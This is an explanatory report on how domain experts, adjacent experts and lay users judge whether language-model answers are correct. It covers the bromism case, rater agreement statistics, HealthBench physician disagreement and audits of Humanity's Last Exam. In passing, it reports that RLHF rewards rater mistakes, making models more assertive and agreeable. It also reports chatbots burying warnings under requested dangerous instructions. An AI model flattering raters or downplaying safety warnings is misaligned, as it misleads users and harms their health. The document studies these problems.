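# Judging whether language model answers are correct with feedback from experts and ordinary users

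## What it means to judge an answer correct, and who judges

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT use them to answer questions on almost any subject. Developers depend on people to judge those answers, both to measure how often a model is right and to train better models. Some of these judges have studied or practised the subject, but many have not, since people tend to ask chatbots about things they do not already know. The two groups often judge the same answer differently.

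*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a case report by physicians, describes a 60-year-old man who read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he concluded that bromide could replace chloride, bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He came to hospital believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day of admission he was hallucinating. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. The physicians never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. They thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient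 looking for a salt substitute.

Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, and the physicians suggest cleaning as a likely one, so the answer is not plainly false. But it is dangerous as advice about food. A physician rejects it for that reason, but the man who asked accepted it. If a developer tested a model on the approval of users like him, this answer would count as a success, and training on that approval would make such answers more common.

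In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade answers from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to 150 questions from a site where doctors reply to patients. They then showed a selection to 96 people recruited online. These readers called the low-accuracy answers valid 87% of the time and the high-accuracy answers valid 95% of the time, a difference too small to rule out chance. They called answers written by doctors valid 81% of the time. GPT-3 is long out of date, so the result is better evidence about readers than about current models. The label "low accuracy" also does not necessarily mean that any physician judged an answer inaccurate. When asked whether everything in an answer was accurate, the physicians could reply yes, maybe or no, and three maybes with one yes were enough for the label.

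### Truth, sufficiency and preference

An answer is correct if what it asserts is true and sufficient for the question, whether or not the reader likes it. Sufficiency is harder to define than truth because every answer leaves something out. Shekar and colleagues dealt with this by having physicians separately score each answer's accuracy, its completeness and how definite a claim it made. If an answer names a sound treatment but omits the alternatives, separate scores let a reviewer mark it accurate but incomplete, rather than having to decide whether the omission makes it inaccurate.

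Whether an omission makes an answer incorrect depends on what is left out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, counts a response as incomplete when it leaves out information critical for patient safety. Such an answer is insufficient, and so incorrect, even if every sentence in it is true. Leaving out a second-best treatment is usually less serious. Raters will still draw the line in different places. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of answers to legal questions, an LLM judge (a language model asked to grade another model's answers) rejected 10.8% of the answers although people had accepted them, and accepted only 0.9% although people had rejected them. Some of the answers that people accepted and the judge rejected were consistent with the facts but underspecified.

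An answer can also be insufficient because it gives a correction too little emphasis. Physicians working on *MedRedFlag* (2026) looked at ten replies in which GPT-5 addressed a false assumption behind a patient's question. In three of them, the correction took up 5% of the text or less. For example, a patient who asks how to tell whether a dangerous diet is working may get a warning followed by detailed instructions on what to monitor. The physicians doubted that the warning would have much effect next to the information the patient wanted.

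Usefulness is a separate quality that depends on what the person who asked can do with the answer. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, raters in many studies found LLM answers more complete or helpful than physicians' answers, and patients often appreciated the extra detail. In several of these studies, clinicians checked accuracy separately and found occasional errors in the same answers, though generally no major harmful ones.

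Preference is a rater's choice of the better of two answers. It may reflect correctness, but it also reflects many other qualities. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and Blunsom (2023) found that preference scores reflect most kinds of error fairly well but under-represent factual errors. They also found that an assertive tone skews how many factual errors people perceive, so asking raters about errors directly does not fully solve the problem. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists other traits that earlier research has linked to favourable ratings, including length and agreement with the user.

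Evaluators can agree on which answer they prefer but disagree on whether an answer is correct. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* had three evaluators, a beginner, an advanced one and an expert, read 70 answers about medicines by physicians and 70 by ChatGPT. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. The beginner judged that 46% of ChatGPT's answers contained factual errors, the advanced evaluator 33% and the expert 56%. Their preferences were consistent with these judgments, since every evaluator found more errors in ChatGPT's answers than in the physicians'. But a developer who had collected only the preferences would not know which statements to fix, or how many.

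### Three kinds of question

Some questions, such as arithmetic problems, have an answer that anyone can check, and exam questions with an answer key come close. Researchers call an answer fixed in advance as correct a reference answer. It allows raters to judge a reply by comparison, without knowing the subject. The comparison can be strict. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) counted a reply to a question with several right options as correct only if it contained exactly those options. An answer key is still only as good as the question, and the study let its medical annotators discard unclear or invalid questions.

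For other questions, the standard is what a profession currently holds. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked dietitians to compare answers, partly on which was more accurate under current nutritional guidelines for a given disease. These standards can change. Bromide salts were an ingredient of many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and hysteria in the early twentieth century, and the US Food and Drug Administration eliminated their use only between 1975 and 1989. A reference answer based on professional consensus can therefore become outdated, so someone has to keep it current.

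Competent people also disagree on some questions. Physicians in the study by Shekar and colleagues could answer "maybe" when information was up for debate or depended heavily on the situation. Such disagreement is different from a question having many good answers. A dietitian could write a dozen different meal plans for the same patient without a colleague objecting to any of them. Szymanski and colleagues point out that a long answer can have an extremely large number of correct versions, and that some of its sentences can be right while others are wrong. A single reference answer is therefore a poor standard for judging long answers, even when the experts agree.

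Real requests combine several kinds of question. Someone who asks about blood pressure tablets may want to know the maximum dose on the label, which drug doctors usually try first, and whether a borderline reading is worth treating. A single verdict on the whole reply doesn't show which of these the rater was judging.

### Experts, adjacent experts and lay users

A domain expert has training or professional practice in the subject of the question. Szymanski and colleagues, for example, recruited ten registered dietitians with an average of 9.6 years of experience and ten clinical psychologists with an average of 15.2, and each group judged answers in its own field. A lay user has no training in the subject. An adjacent expert trained in the same broad field but not in the specialty the question belongs to.

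Whether someone is an expert in this sense depends on the question. A cardiologist is a domain expert on heart failure, an adjacent expert on eczema and a lay user on tax law. *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o* compares pediatricians with pediatric pulmonologists, who specialise in children's lungs, as judges of answers about cough. The pediatricians are adjacent experts on a rare lung disease, but both groups are domain experts on an ordinary cold. The man who ate bromide had studied nutrition in college, which inspired his experiment, but he was evidently a lay user on the toxicity of bromide.

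Most users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they already knew. One relied instead on whether the wording seemed odd. These are self-reports, so they leave out any errors the users missed. Specialists judge answers differently. For example, *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that scholars pay attention to numbers, tables and technical precision.

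Studies often call their raters "physicians" when "adjacent experts" would be more exact. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians to rate chatbot answers to 30 posts from a public forum for all kinds of medical questions. The physicians' specialties included general practice, dermatology, radiology and anaesthetics, so each rater was probably working outside their own specialty on many of the posts. The study excluded medical students to separate experts clearly from non-experts, but it did not separate physicians rating within their specialty from those rating outside it.

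In the same study, physicians and lay participants rated different qualities, which makes their scores hard to compare. The physicians scored accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, and their scores differed clearly between the three chatbots. The ten lay participants scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice, and gave all three chatbots similarly high marks. These results don't show whether lay users can tell good medical answers from bad ones, because the lay participants did not rate accuracy, and chatbots that differ in accuracy can be equally easy to read.

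### What a judgment looks like and how it reaches the model

The simplest judgment is right or wrong. Graded judgments also record how much an error matters. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of false statements in medical answers, raters read one section of a chatbot's reply and choose among four options: it contains incorrect information that would hinder the patient, it contains errors too minor to matter, it contains no errors, or the rater cannot judge without further research. The last option keeps guesses out of the data. Raters also see reviewers' comments and judge the section again, assuming the comments are correct. Any remaining disagreement is mostly about how serious an error has to be to matter, since the raters are now working from the same facts.

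Many studies ask raters to score answers on a numerical scale, usually from 1 to 5. Scales are quick to fill in, but one rater may give a 4 where another would give a 3. A rubric, which is a written list of criteria for marking an answer, leaves raters less room to differ. However, whoever writes the rubric also makes part of the judgment, because a rater who follows it closely will not penalise an omission that the writer did not foresee.

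Judges can also choose between two answers instead of rating each on a scale. Szymanski and colleagues had experts pick the better of two outputs, first overall and then on specific aspects such as accuracy, clarity and fit to the individual. Statistical methods such as the Bradley–Terry model can turn many such choices into scores. But if both answers recommend using bromide as table salt, the judge must still pick one, and the choice does not record that both are wrong.

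Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also usually relies on choices. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, people rank several of a model's outputs by some criterion. Second, the developer combines the rankings if more than one person judged the same output. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that assigns a score to any possible output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Facts affect this process only through the raters' judgments, so training also rewards whatever the raters reward by mistake. Hosking and Blunsom offer preliminary evidence of this, finding that assertiveness increased disproportionately in models trained on human feedback.

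Coyne argues that developers seldom say what role they think raters' judgments play. Raters may extend the developer's own views to more cases, which is how the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, described their work. The researchers used agreement with their own rankings to select raters. Raters may instead provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. Each role calls for different raters. A developer who wants to know whether a dose is safe needs raters who know about drugs. One who wants to know what the public finds offensive needs a representative sample, in which a pharmacologist's opinion counts no more than anyone else's. Coyne advises splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and choosing raters for each.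 Lay users would then have the final say on whether they understood an answer, but not on whether it was true.

### Measuring agreement

When no reference answer exists, researchers often fall back on checking whether raters agree with one another. The raw percentage is misleading, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 answers, each approves 80, and they give the same verdict on 80. If they had approved at random at those rates, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the answers and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.68. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

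κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low kappa here is fair because the raters often disagreed about which answers to reject, and those answers matter most to a developer looking for errors. Each rater approved 80 of the 100 answers, and they agreed on 80, so both must have approved 70 and both rejected 10. Each therefore rejected only half of the 20 answers the other rejected. If each had approved 50 answers instead, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

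Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is used for numerical scores and estimates how much of their variation comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters and noise. For the three evaluators of advice on medicines, alpha was 0.943 on which answer was better and 0.486 on whether an answer contained factual errors.

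These figures depend on what material the raters have as well as on who they are. For *Beyond Case Law*, two of the authors marked answers to legal questions using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. Their kappa was 0.88, and the paper notes that marking under these conditions did not need specialised legal expertise. Raters with a reference answer still have to use some judgment. The medical annotators in the Polish exam study also had a reference answer, and their agreement with an LLM judge was 0.649. The annotators tended to look for clinically or linguistically important errors, while the LLM judge relied more on overlap with the wording of the reference.

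High agreement is reassuring only if the question has a right answer for raters to agree on. Coyne considers agreement statistics suitable for questions of fact, but not where raters represent a population whose views vary. Even on questions of fact, raters can share a mistake or reach the same verdict for unrelated reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* gives an example in which a clinician and an LLM judge both marked a reply as incomplete, which kappa would count as agreement. The clinician wanted a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The LLM judge listed missing contraindications such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, and missing advice on when to seek help.

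## How experts check an answer

Organisers of careful expert reviews ask each reviewer to say what is wrong with an answer, because otherwise nobody would notice when two reviewers give the same verdict for unrelated reasons. They follow steps that each guard against a different mistake: they choose reviewers, decide what counts as a correct answer, have the reviewers mark separately, resolve disagreements and then assign a label.

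### The steps of a review

An expert in a neighbouring area can miss an error that a specialist would see. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited several physics benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions used to compare models. The organisers matched each problem to a physicist from its subfield.

Before judging the model's answer, the physicists checked that the problem was well posed and that the reference answer was right, because a correct answer can be marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong. In two of the benchmarks, they repaired faulty problems where they could, for example by adding a missing boundary condition, and excluded the ones they couldn't repair.

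Graders can use a reference answer without requiring its exact wording. *LabCompiler* (2026) tests a system for carrying out laboratory protocols that contain mistakes. Experts approved a corrected version of each faulty protocol, but the researchers also accept the same repair in other words. For longer answers, a rubric can allow similar flexibility. Physicians wrote the rubric criteria for HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI.

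Next the reviewers mark independently, so that one person's opinion doesn't sway another's. Hiding the answer key from them also helps. *HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what a given character would do. To check its key, three experts picked the most likely of four responses to each question without seeing the key. All three matched the key on 157 of 176 questions, and two of the three matched it on the other 19.

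Adjudication is meant to distinguish a reviewer's mistake from a fault in the question. A fourth expert ruled on those 19 questions and upheld the answer key every time. The first three experts could not be swayed by the key because it was hidden from them, but the fourth saw it when comparing its response with the alternatives. The key may have been right on all 19 questions, or the fourth expert may have deferred to it.

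Some teams vote instead. Reviewers of *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reached a consensus on a question when at least three experts had voted and two-thirds of them agreed on whether it needed changing. The reviewers all came from the consortium that wrote the questions, and they may have known who wrote each one, which would make it harder to reject a colleague's work.

Finally, the reviewers label the answer. A label of only "right" or "wrong" would leave out much of what they have learned, so the physicists assigned each apparent failure one of three causes. It was a benchmark error if the question or reference answer was faulty, and a grader error if a correct answer had been marked wrong, perhaps because the model had written an equivalent formula. Only the remaining cases counted as model errors.

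### What ten scientists noticed

A procedure like this doesn't determine what a reviewer looks for while reading. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied this by watching scientists judge answers about their own papers, which they were especially well qualified to do.

To build a list of possible errors, two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions about their own papers, put them to a question-answering system and commented on the answers. The scientists and a model developer then each tagged the comments with short descriptions of what had gone wrong. Of the 49 different tags, both sides used 20, only the scientists used 15 and only the developer used 14. The developer's tags tended to concern how the system extracted and processed text, while the scientists focused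 more on scholarly quality and whether an answer would mislead a reader.

One of the 68 questions asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The system described a test but left out the main one, which had provided most of the lessons for improving the array. The scientist tagged the answer as incomplete and as a chronological error, because it misrepresented the sequence of tests. The developer tagged it as lacking detail and missing crucial information, but did not identify the problem with the order of events. The developer was working from the scientist's written comment and might have noticed less from the answer alone.

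The team sorted the tags into a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories:

- incorrect answers, including self-contradictions and misreadings of the paper
- hallucinations, which are invented terms, figures, citations or other content
- incomplete answers
- misinterpretations of the question
- failures to combine information from several places or papers
- formatting problems, such as wordiness or wrong notation
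- system failures, such as not retrieving the relevant passage

Incorrect and incomplete answers are separate categories because they need different fixes. A wrong number needs to be checked against the source, while a missing number may only need a follow-up question. Labels this specific can also be used to train a model.

Ten other scientists, all from NASA's Langley Research Center with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then tried the schema. Each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers and spent two hours reading the answers and thinking aloud. They first commented freely, then worked through a checklist of 34 questions based on the schema.

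Many of the experts deliberately tested the system. One combined easy and very hard parts in the same question, and another wrote misleading questions to see whether the system would accept a false premise. All ten compared the answers with their papers. They also considered whether they had contributed to a bad answer. One scientist decided that the wording of a question had invited an unexpected reading.

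Without being prompted, all ten experts found answers that misinterpreted their papers and answers that were incomplete. Some of these errors would be very hard for an outsider to see. When asked what a diffractive optic is, the system gave a fluent explanation involving reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. A scientist in the field pointed out that the device works by diffraction. The same scientist had also asked how such optics are made, and the system gave an almost entirely accurate description of their properties and uses instead.

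Citations were the main thing the scientists overlooked. Only one of the ten set out to check whether the references in the answers were real. Another noticed a problem by chance, because the system had got the scientist's own name wrong. With the checklist, the number who identified invented citation details rose from one to eight. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know how often models invent references, and that checking them takes a lot of work in a timed session.

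The checklist always came second, so part of the improvement may come from reading the answers again. It also covered only errors the team had identified in the first phase, so it omitted the invented equations and false technical claims that the scientists found in the free part of the session. The free reading and the checklist each caught errors that the other would have missed. The answers came from Mixtral-8x7B, a small model that is now well out of date, so how often each error appeared matters less than which errors the experts overlooked.

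### Humanity's Last Exam

Experts also make mistakes when writing reference answers, and those mistakes affect the scores of every model tested against those answers. The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, supplied the questions.

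Each contributor submitted a question, its answer and a rationale. The organisers first tested the question on several leading models and sent it to reviewers only if the models failed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the account of the exam published in Nature, reports more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions for review. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, and in a second round organisers and reviewers approved the final selection.

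According to the reviewer instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, each of these reviews should take three to five minutes. Reviewers did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes. They mainly checked that a question followed the guidelines. After release, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

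FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, grew suspicious of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam after testing its own agent on them. It checked the questions without images, using the agent and independent experts, and found that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed publications. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that there were 321 of these questions and that the literature supported about half of the answers. For roughly another 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation.

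One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key listed oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it, theory predicts that it would be a solid, and published surveys of Earth's noble gases omit it. Another question asked how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the answer key listed one hour. FutureHouse interpreted the relevant US standard as applying that limit only to vials and requiring ampules to be used immediately. An independent expert agreed with this interpretation.

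FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models fail. Contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool, and a question could enter only if the models got it wrong. A wrong answer key helps a question pass this check, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If, hypothetically, 3,500 of the 70,000 attempts (5%) had wrong keys and nearly all of them passed, they would make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. A filter for difficulty can therefore turn a modest error rate into a serious one. With so many wrong keys, reviewers would need to be more careful than usual, which is hard in five minutes.

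### Why the estimates differ

The exam's organisers ran their own audits, starting by having students from leading US universities solve 200 questions in full. They used the results to remove or revise questions with similar faults, then repeated the exercise on 200 others. Auditors, organisers and the original authors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports a final expert disagreement rate of 15.4%, which would be about 385 of the 2,500 questions.

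A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, prompted by FutureHouse's findings, gave a figure of about 18%. It also used several reviewers and let the author reply. If the organisers had flagged a question whenever a single expert dissented, the figure would have been 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's. They defend the lower figure by saying that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed.

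Counting a question as faulty whenever any expert objects exaggerates the number of errors, while requiring a majority to object misses some of them. Suppose three experts review a sound question, and each has a 5% chance of objecting by mistake. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, while the chance that two or more object is under 1%. If the question is faulty and each expert has a 60% chance of noticing, at least one will notice 94% of the time, but two or more will notice only 65% of the time.

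Discussion can improve on both rules, because whoever finds the decisive paper can show it to the others. But persistence can sway a discussion as well as evidence, and question authors have a stake in defending their questions. The 18% is probably a better estimate than the 25% if evidence settled the discussions, and too low if reviewers gave in to authors who insisted.

The organisers give two further reasons for disagreement. In some multiple-choice questions, the correct answer is only the most plausible option, but outside reviewers looked for proof that it was true. Other questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which a reviewer may not be able to find in the literature. However, an answer that only its author can confirm makes a poor reference answer, even if it is true, and the exam's rules called for answers that experts in the field accept.

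Even the lowest of these estimates is a problem for comparing strong models. If 15% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%, and a model could score higher only by reproducing some of the errors.

### Revising the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its rationale separately. Several models also attempted each question repeatedly, to show where their answers differed from the answer key. In-house experts then approved a question only if they had positive reasons to think it was sound. Just 668 questions passed unchanged.

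For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections that kept the question's original purpose, and in-house experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions, though in some of them only the rationale had been wrong. The remaining 689 were labelled uncertain so that reviewers would not have to guess, each with a note on the expertise needed to settle it.

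Some of the corrections are easy to confirm. One answer key placed the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, in the reticular formation. The correct location is the midbrain, where the nerve originates. A chemistry question used the wrong molecular masses, so it had no correct answer.

Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the original and corrected versions of the questions without images. In the table, "edited questions" are those whose problem or answer the team changed, and all figures are percentages of correct answers.

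| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 48 | 19 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 47 | 20 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 43 | 14 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 39 | 14 | 48 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30 | 38 | 14 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 36 | 8 | 47 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 29 | 8 | 43 |

The gains on the edited questions are about four times those on the whole exam, which implies that the team changed the problem or answer in roughly a quarter of the questions. The corrections broke one tie but otherwise left the ranking on the whole exam unchanged. The original exam was therefore nearly as good for finding the best model, although its faulty keys understated every model's accuracy by about ten points.

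The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Models helped to flag suspect questions and propose repairs, so a mistake that many models share could have entered the new key and raised their scores. Experts made the final decisions, and the team treated agreement among models as a clue rather than proof, but no comparison shows how well this worked. Alibaba also makes one of the models in the table, Qwen3-Max, although its score rose no more than its rivals' scores did.

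### Which safeguards are worth paying for

Access to sources has the most direct support of the possible safeguards. FutureHouse found conflicts by searching the literature, and the exam's organisers found that a single old paper could settle a dispute. But the NASA scientists had their own papers available and still did not check most citations. Reviewers need an explicit instruction to open the sources. Some of this work does not need an expert, since software can check whether a cited paper exists.

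None of these studies varied review time alone, so the case for more time rests on what short reviews missed. Reviewing each of the exam's 2,500 questions once for five minutes takes about 208 hours. Having three experts spend an hour each on every question would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. More time also isn't a complete remedy. The NASA sessions allowed about ten minutes per answer, and the scientists found the checklist tiring.

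Adding a second and third reviewer helps mainly because it exposes disagreements, which someone then investigates. Most of the effort goes into the independent marking. In the *HEART-Bench* audit, three experts made 528 separate judgments and the adjudicator made only 19 more. Payment can undermine the checking if it rewards one verdict over another. The experts who selected some of the protocols for *LabCompiler* received $10 for each one they kept, which gave them a reason to keep doubtful cases.

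Few projects can fully review every question, so many select which ones to check. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on the Islamic scholarly tradition, used models' results in a trial run to pick out suspect questions. Experts then confirmed and corrected faults in 112 of them, or 3.2% of the benchmark. This method directs experts to likely errors, but it can miss an error in the answer key if the models give the same wrong answer. The *BioEVAL* team partly addressed this by reviewing the 20 questions on which every model's answer had matched the key, as well as the 20 on which the fewest had. Neither method shows how many errors remain in the unreviewed questions, so experts also have to check a random sample to estimate that number.

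## How far experts in one profession agree

How far members of one profession agree depends on what researchers ask them to judge. Physicians who mark short exam answers right or wrong agree fairly well, but three psychiatrists who scored replies about mental health from 1 to 5 agreed poorly. An expert can sometimes settle a disagreement by producing a source, but disagreements over long answers are often about judgments such as whether a warning is clear enough or whether the chatbot should have asked another question first.

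### The parts of a disagreement

Suppose two physicians judge whether each of the same 100 answers gives adequate safety advice, and one passes 80 while the other passes 70. Some of their disagreement arises because the first physician is more lenient in general. This part is the easiest to deal with because researchers can see it in each rater's pass rate and adjust for it.

The criterion also affects the verdicts, since fewer answers will pass "asks for the details it needs" than "is polite". But a demanding criterion lowers both physicians' pass rates, so it doesn't make them disagree unless they interpret its wording differently.

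Raters also react differently to particular cases. A physician who is lenient in general may be strict about fever in infants, and the physician's average over 100 answers hides this. The same physician may also pass an answer on Monday and fail it on Friday. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call differences in leniency "level noise", differing reactions to particular cases "pattern noise", and inconsistency over time "occasion noise". Researchers need the same person to judge the same answer twice to tell pattern noise from occasion noise, but they seldom arrange this.

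### Sixty thousand verdicts from physicians

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases from one part of the benchmark. Each case combines a conversation, a model's reply and one of 34 criteria, which physicians marked as met or not met. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

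In HealthBench, physicians agreed on 77.5% of judgments. But they marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so chance would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.36. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and had pairs of physicians judge 911 criteria. They agreed on 75.6%, slightly less than in the original, but kappa was higher, at 0.51, which implies that they marked criteria as met only about half the time.

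Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variance of the verdicts by source. Differences in physicians' general leniency accounted for 2.4% of it and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is residual variance, which neither factor explains.

The small share for leniency means that differences in how strictly physicians mark are not the main cause of disputes. Removing the votes of the seven physicians whose marking stood out most lowered the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion affects whether an answer passes more than whether physicians disagree about it. It explains 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disputes, depending on the measure.

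The 81.8% residual combines disagreement about particular cases with real differences between answers, because the statistical model has no term for the case. When some answers meet a criterion and others plainly fail it, that difference ends up in the residual even if every physician sees it. The published totals allow a rough separation of the two. Two physicians who judge the same case disagree about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within cases is half that figure, 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. So about 60% of the variance comes from different verdicts on the same case, and leniency explains very little of that. Real differences between answers judged on the same criterion make up between 20% and 25% of the total, or more than a quarter of the residual.

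The 60% still includes both pattern noise and occasion noise, which can't be separated because no physician graded the same case twice. Physicians' inconsistency with their own judgments could account for a large part of it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Also, 94.1% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two graders, so when they disagreed, there was no majority to show which one was the outlier.

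### Which answers physicians dispute

Physicians mostly agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. Borgohain and Mariathas used the average pass rate as a rough measure of quality. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases where nearly all the verdicts were favourable and on 38.5% of cases where fewer than half were. This comparison is partly circular, because a case on which two physicians split has a pass rate of 50%. With a measure of quality designed to avoid most of this circularity, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation in disputes.

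In the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two separate groups of physicians marked the same answers from 11 models against lists of 30 yes-or-no criteria, which produced 82,500 pairs of verdicts. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the model. Macro-F1 averages agreement on met criteria and agreement on unmet criteria, and equals 1 if the groups match perfectly. The cases with low agreement often involved plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as a follow-up plan or the point at which a symptom becomes an emergency. For example, if an answer tells a patient to "see a doctor if it gets worse", one physician may accept this as advice on when to seek urgent care, while another may want the warning signs listed. The differences between models are harder to interpret because the number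 of physicians varied by model.

Experts who disagree may differ only slightly. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, a 2026 study of values in clinical decisions, eight physicians tagged whether each option in a case promoted a given value, violated it or was neutral. Pairs of physicians chose the same tag 59% of the time. In 83% of their disagreements, one of them had chosen "neutral". They rarely chose opposite tags and more often differed on whether an effect was big enough to count.

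Missing information also makes disputes more likely. Separately from the grading, physicians had labelled some HealthBench conversations as uncertain, either because the user had left out details or written ambiguously, so that a follow-up question could help, or because medical knowledge was unsettled. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disputes across 8,526 cases with these labels.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share disputed |
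|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or unclear details | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a dispute are the share of cases that physicians disputed divided by the share they did not. The odds are 0.280 / 0.720, or 0.39, when details are missing and 0.132 / 0.868, or 0.15, when there is no uncertainty, which gives an odds ratio of 2.55. For real medical ambiguity, the odds ratio is 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

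Physicians disagreed no more often when medicine had no settled answer. But they were judging whether a reply met a criterion, and two physicians who would prescribe different treatments can still agree that a reply admits the evidence is mixed. So medical ambiguity might increase disagreement when raters have to say which treatment is right. Conversations that lack details may have criteria that are harder to apply, which could account for some of the effect of missing details. HealthBench's criteria on seeking context had the highest rate of disputes of any group, at 30%. The labels also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disputes.

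Most disputes are still hard to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas built a model to predict which cases physicians would dispute, using features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, the model would pick the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers can't yet rely on such a model to send only the disputed cases to extra reviewers.

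### A weak test of specialist knowledge

Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when judging cases in their own specialty. If this held up, developers could save money by hiring any available physician instead of finding the right specialist. But the data did not include the physicians' specialties, so the researchers inferred them. They had a language model assign each conversation to a specialty, then treated each physician as a specialist in the field they had graded most often.

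This method probably mislabelled many physicians. They averaged 0.42 on a measure where 1 means that all of a physician's cases came from one field. Family medicine and internal medicine made up 41% of the conversations, so a cardiologist with a mixed workload could easily have been counted as a family doctor. Such errors make a real effect look smaller, and the researchers call the test underpowered.

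The test also measured disagreement, not accuracy. Two radiologists who both miss an error in an answer about eczema agree with each other, while a dermatologist who notices it disagrees with them. Even if the specialties were accurate, finding that they had no effect on disagreement would not show that adjacent experts judge as accurately as domain experts.

### Three psychiatrists

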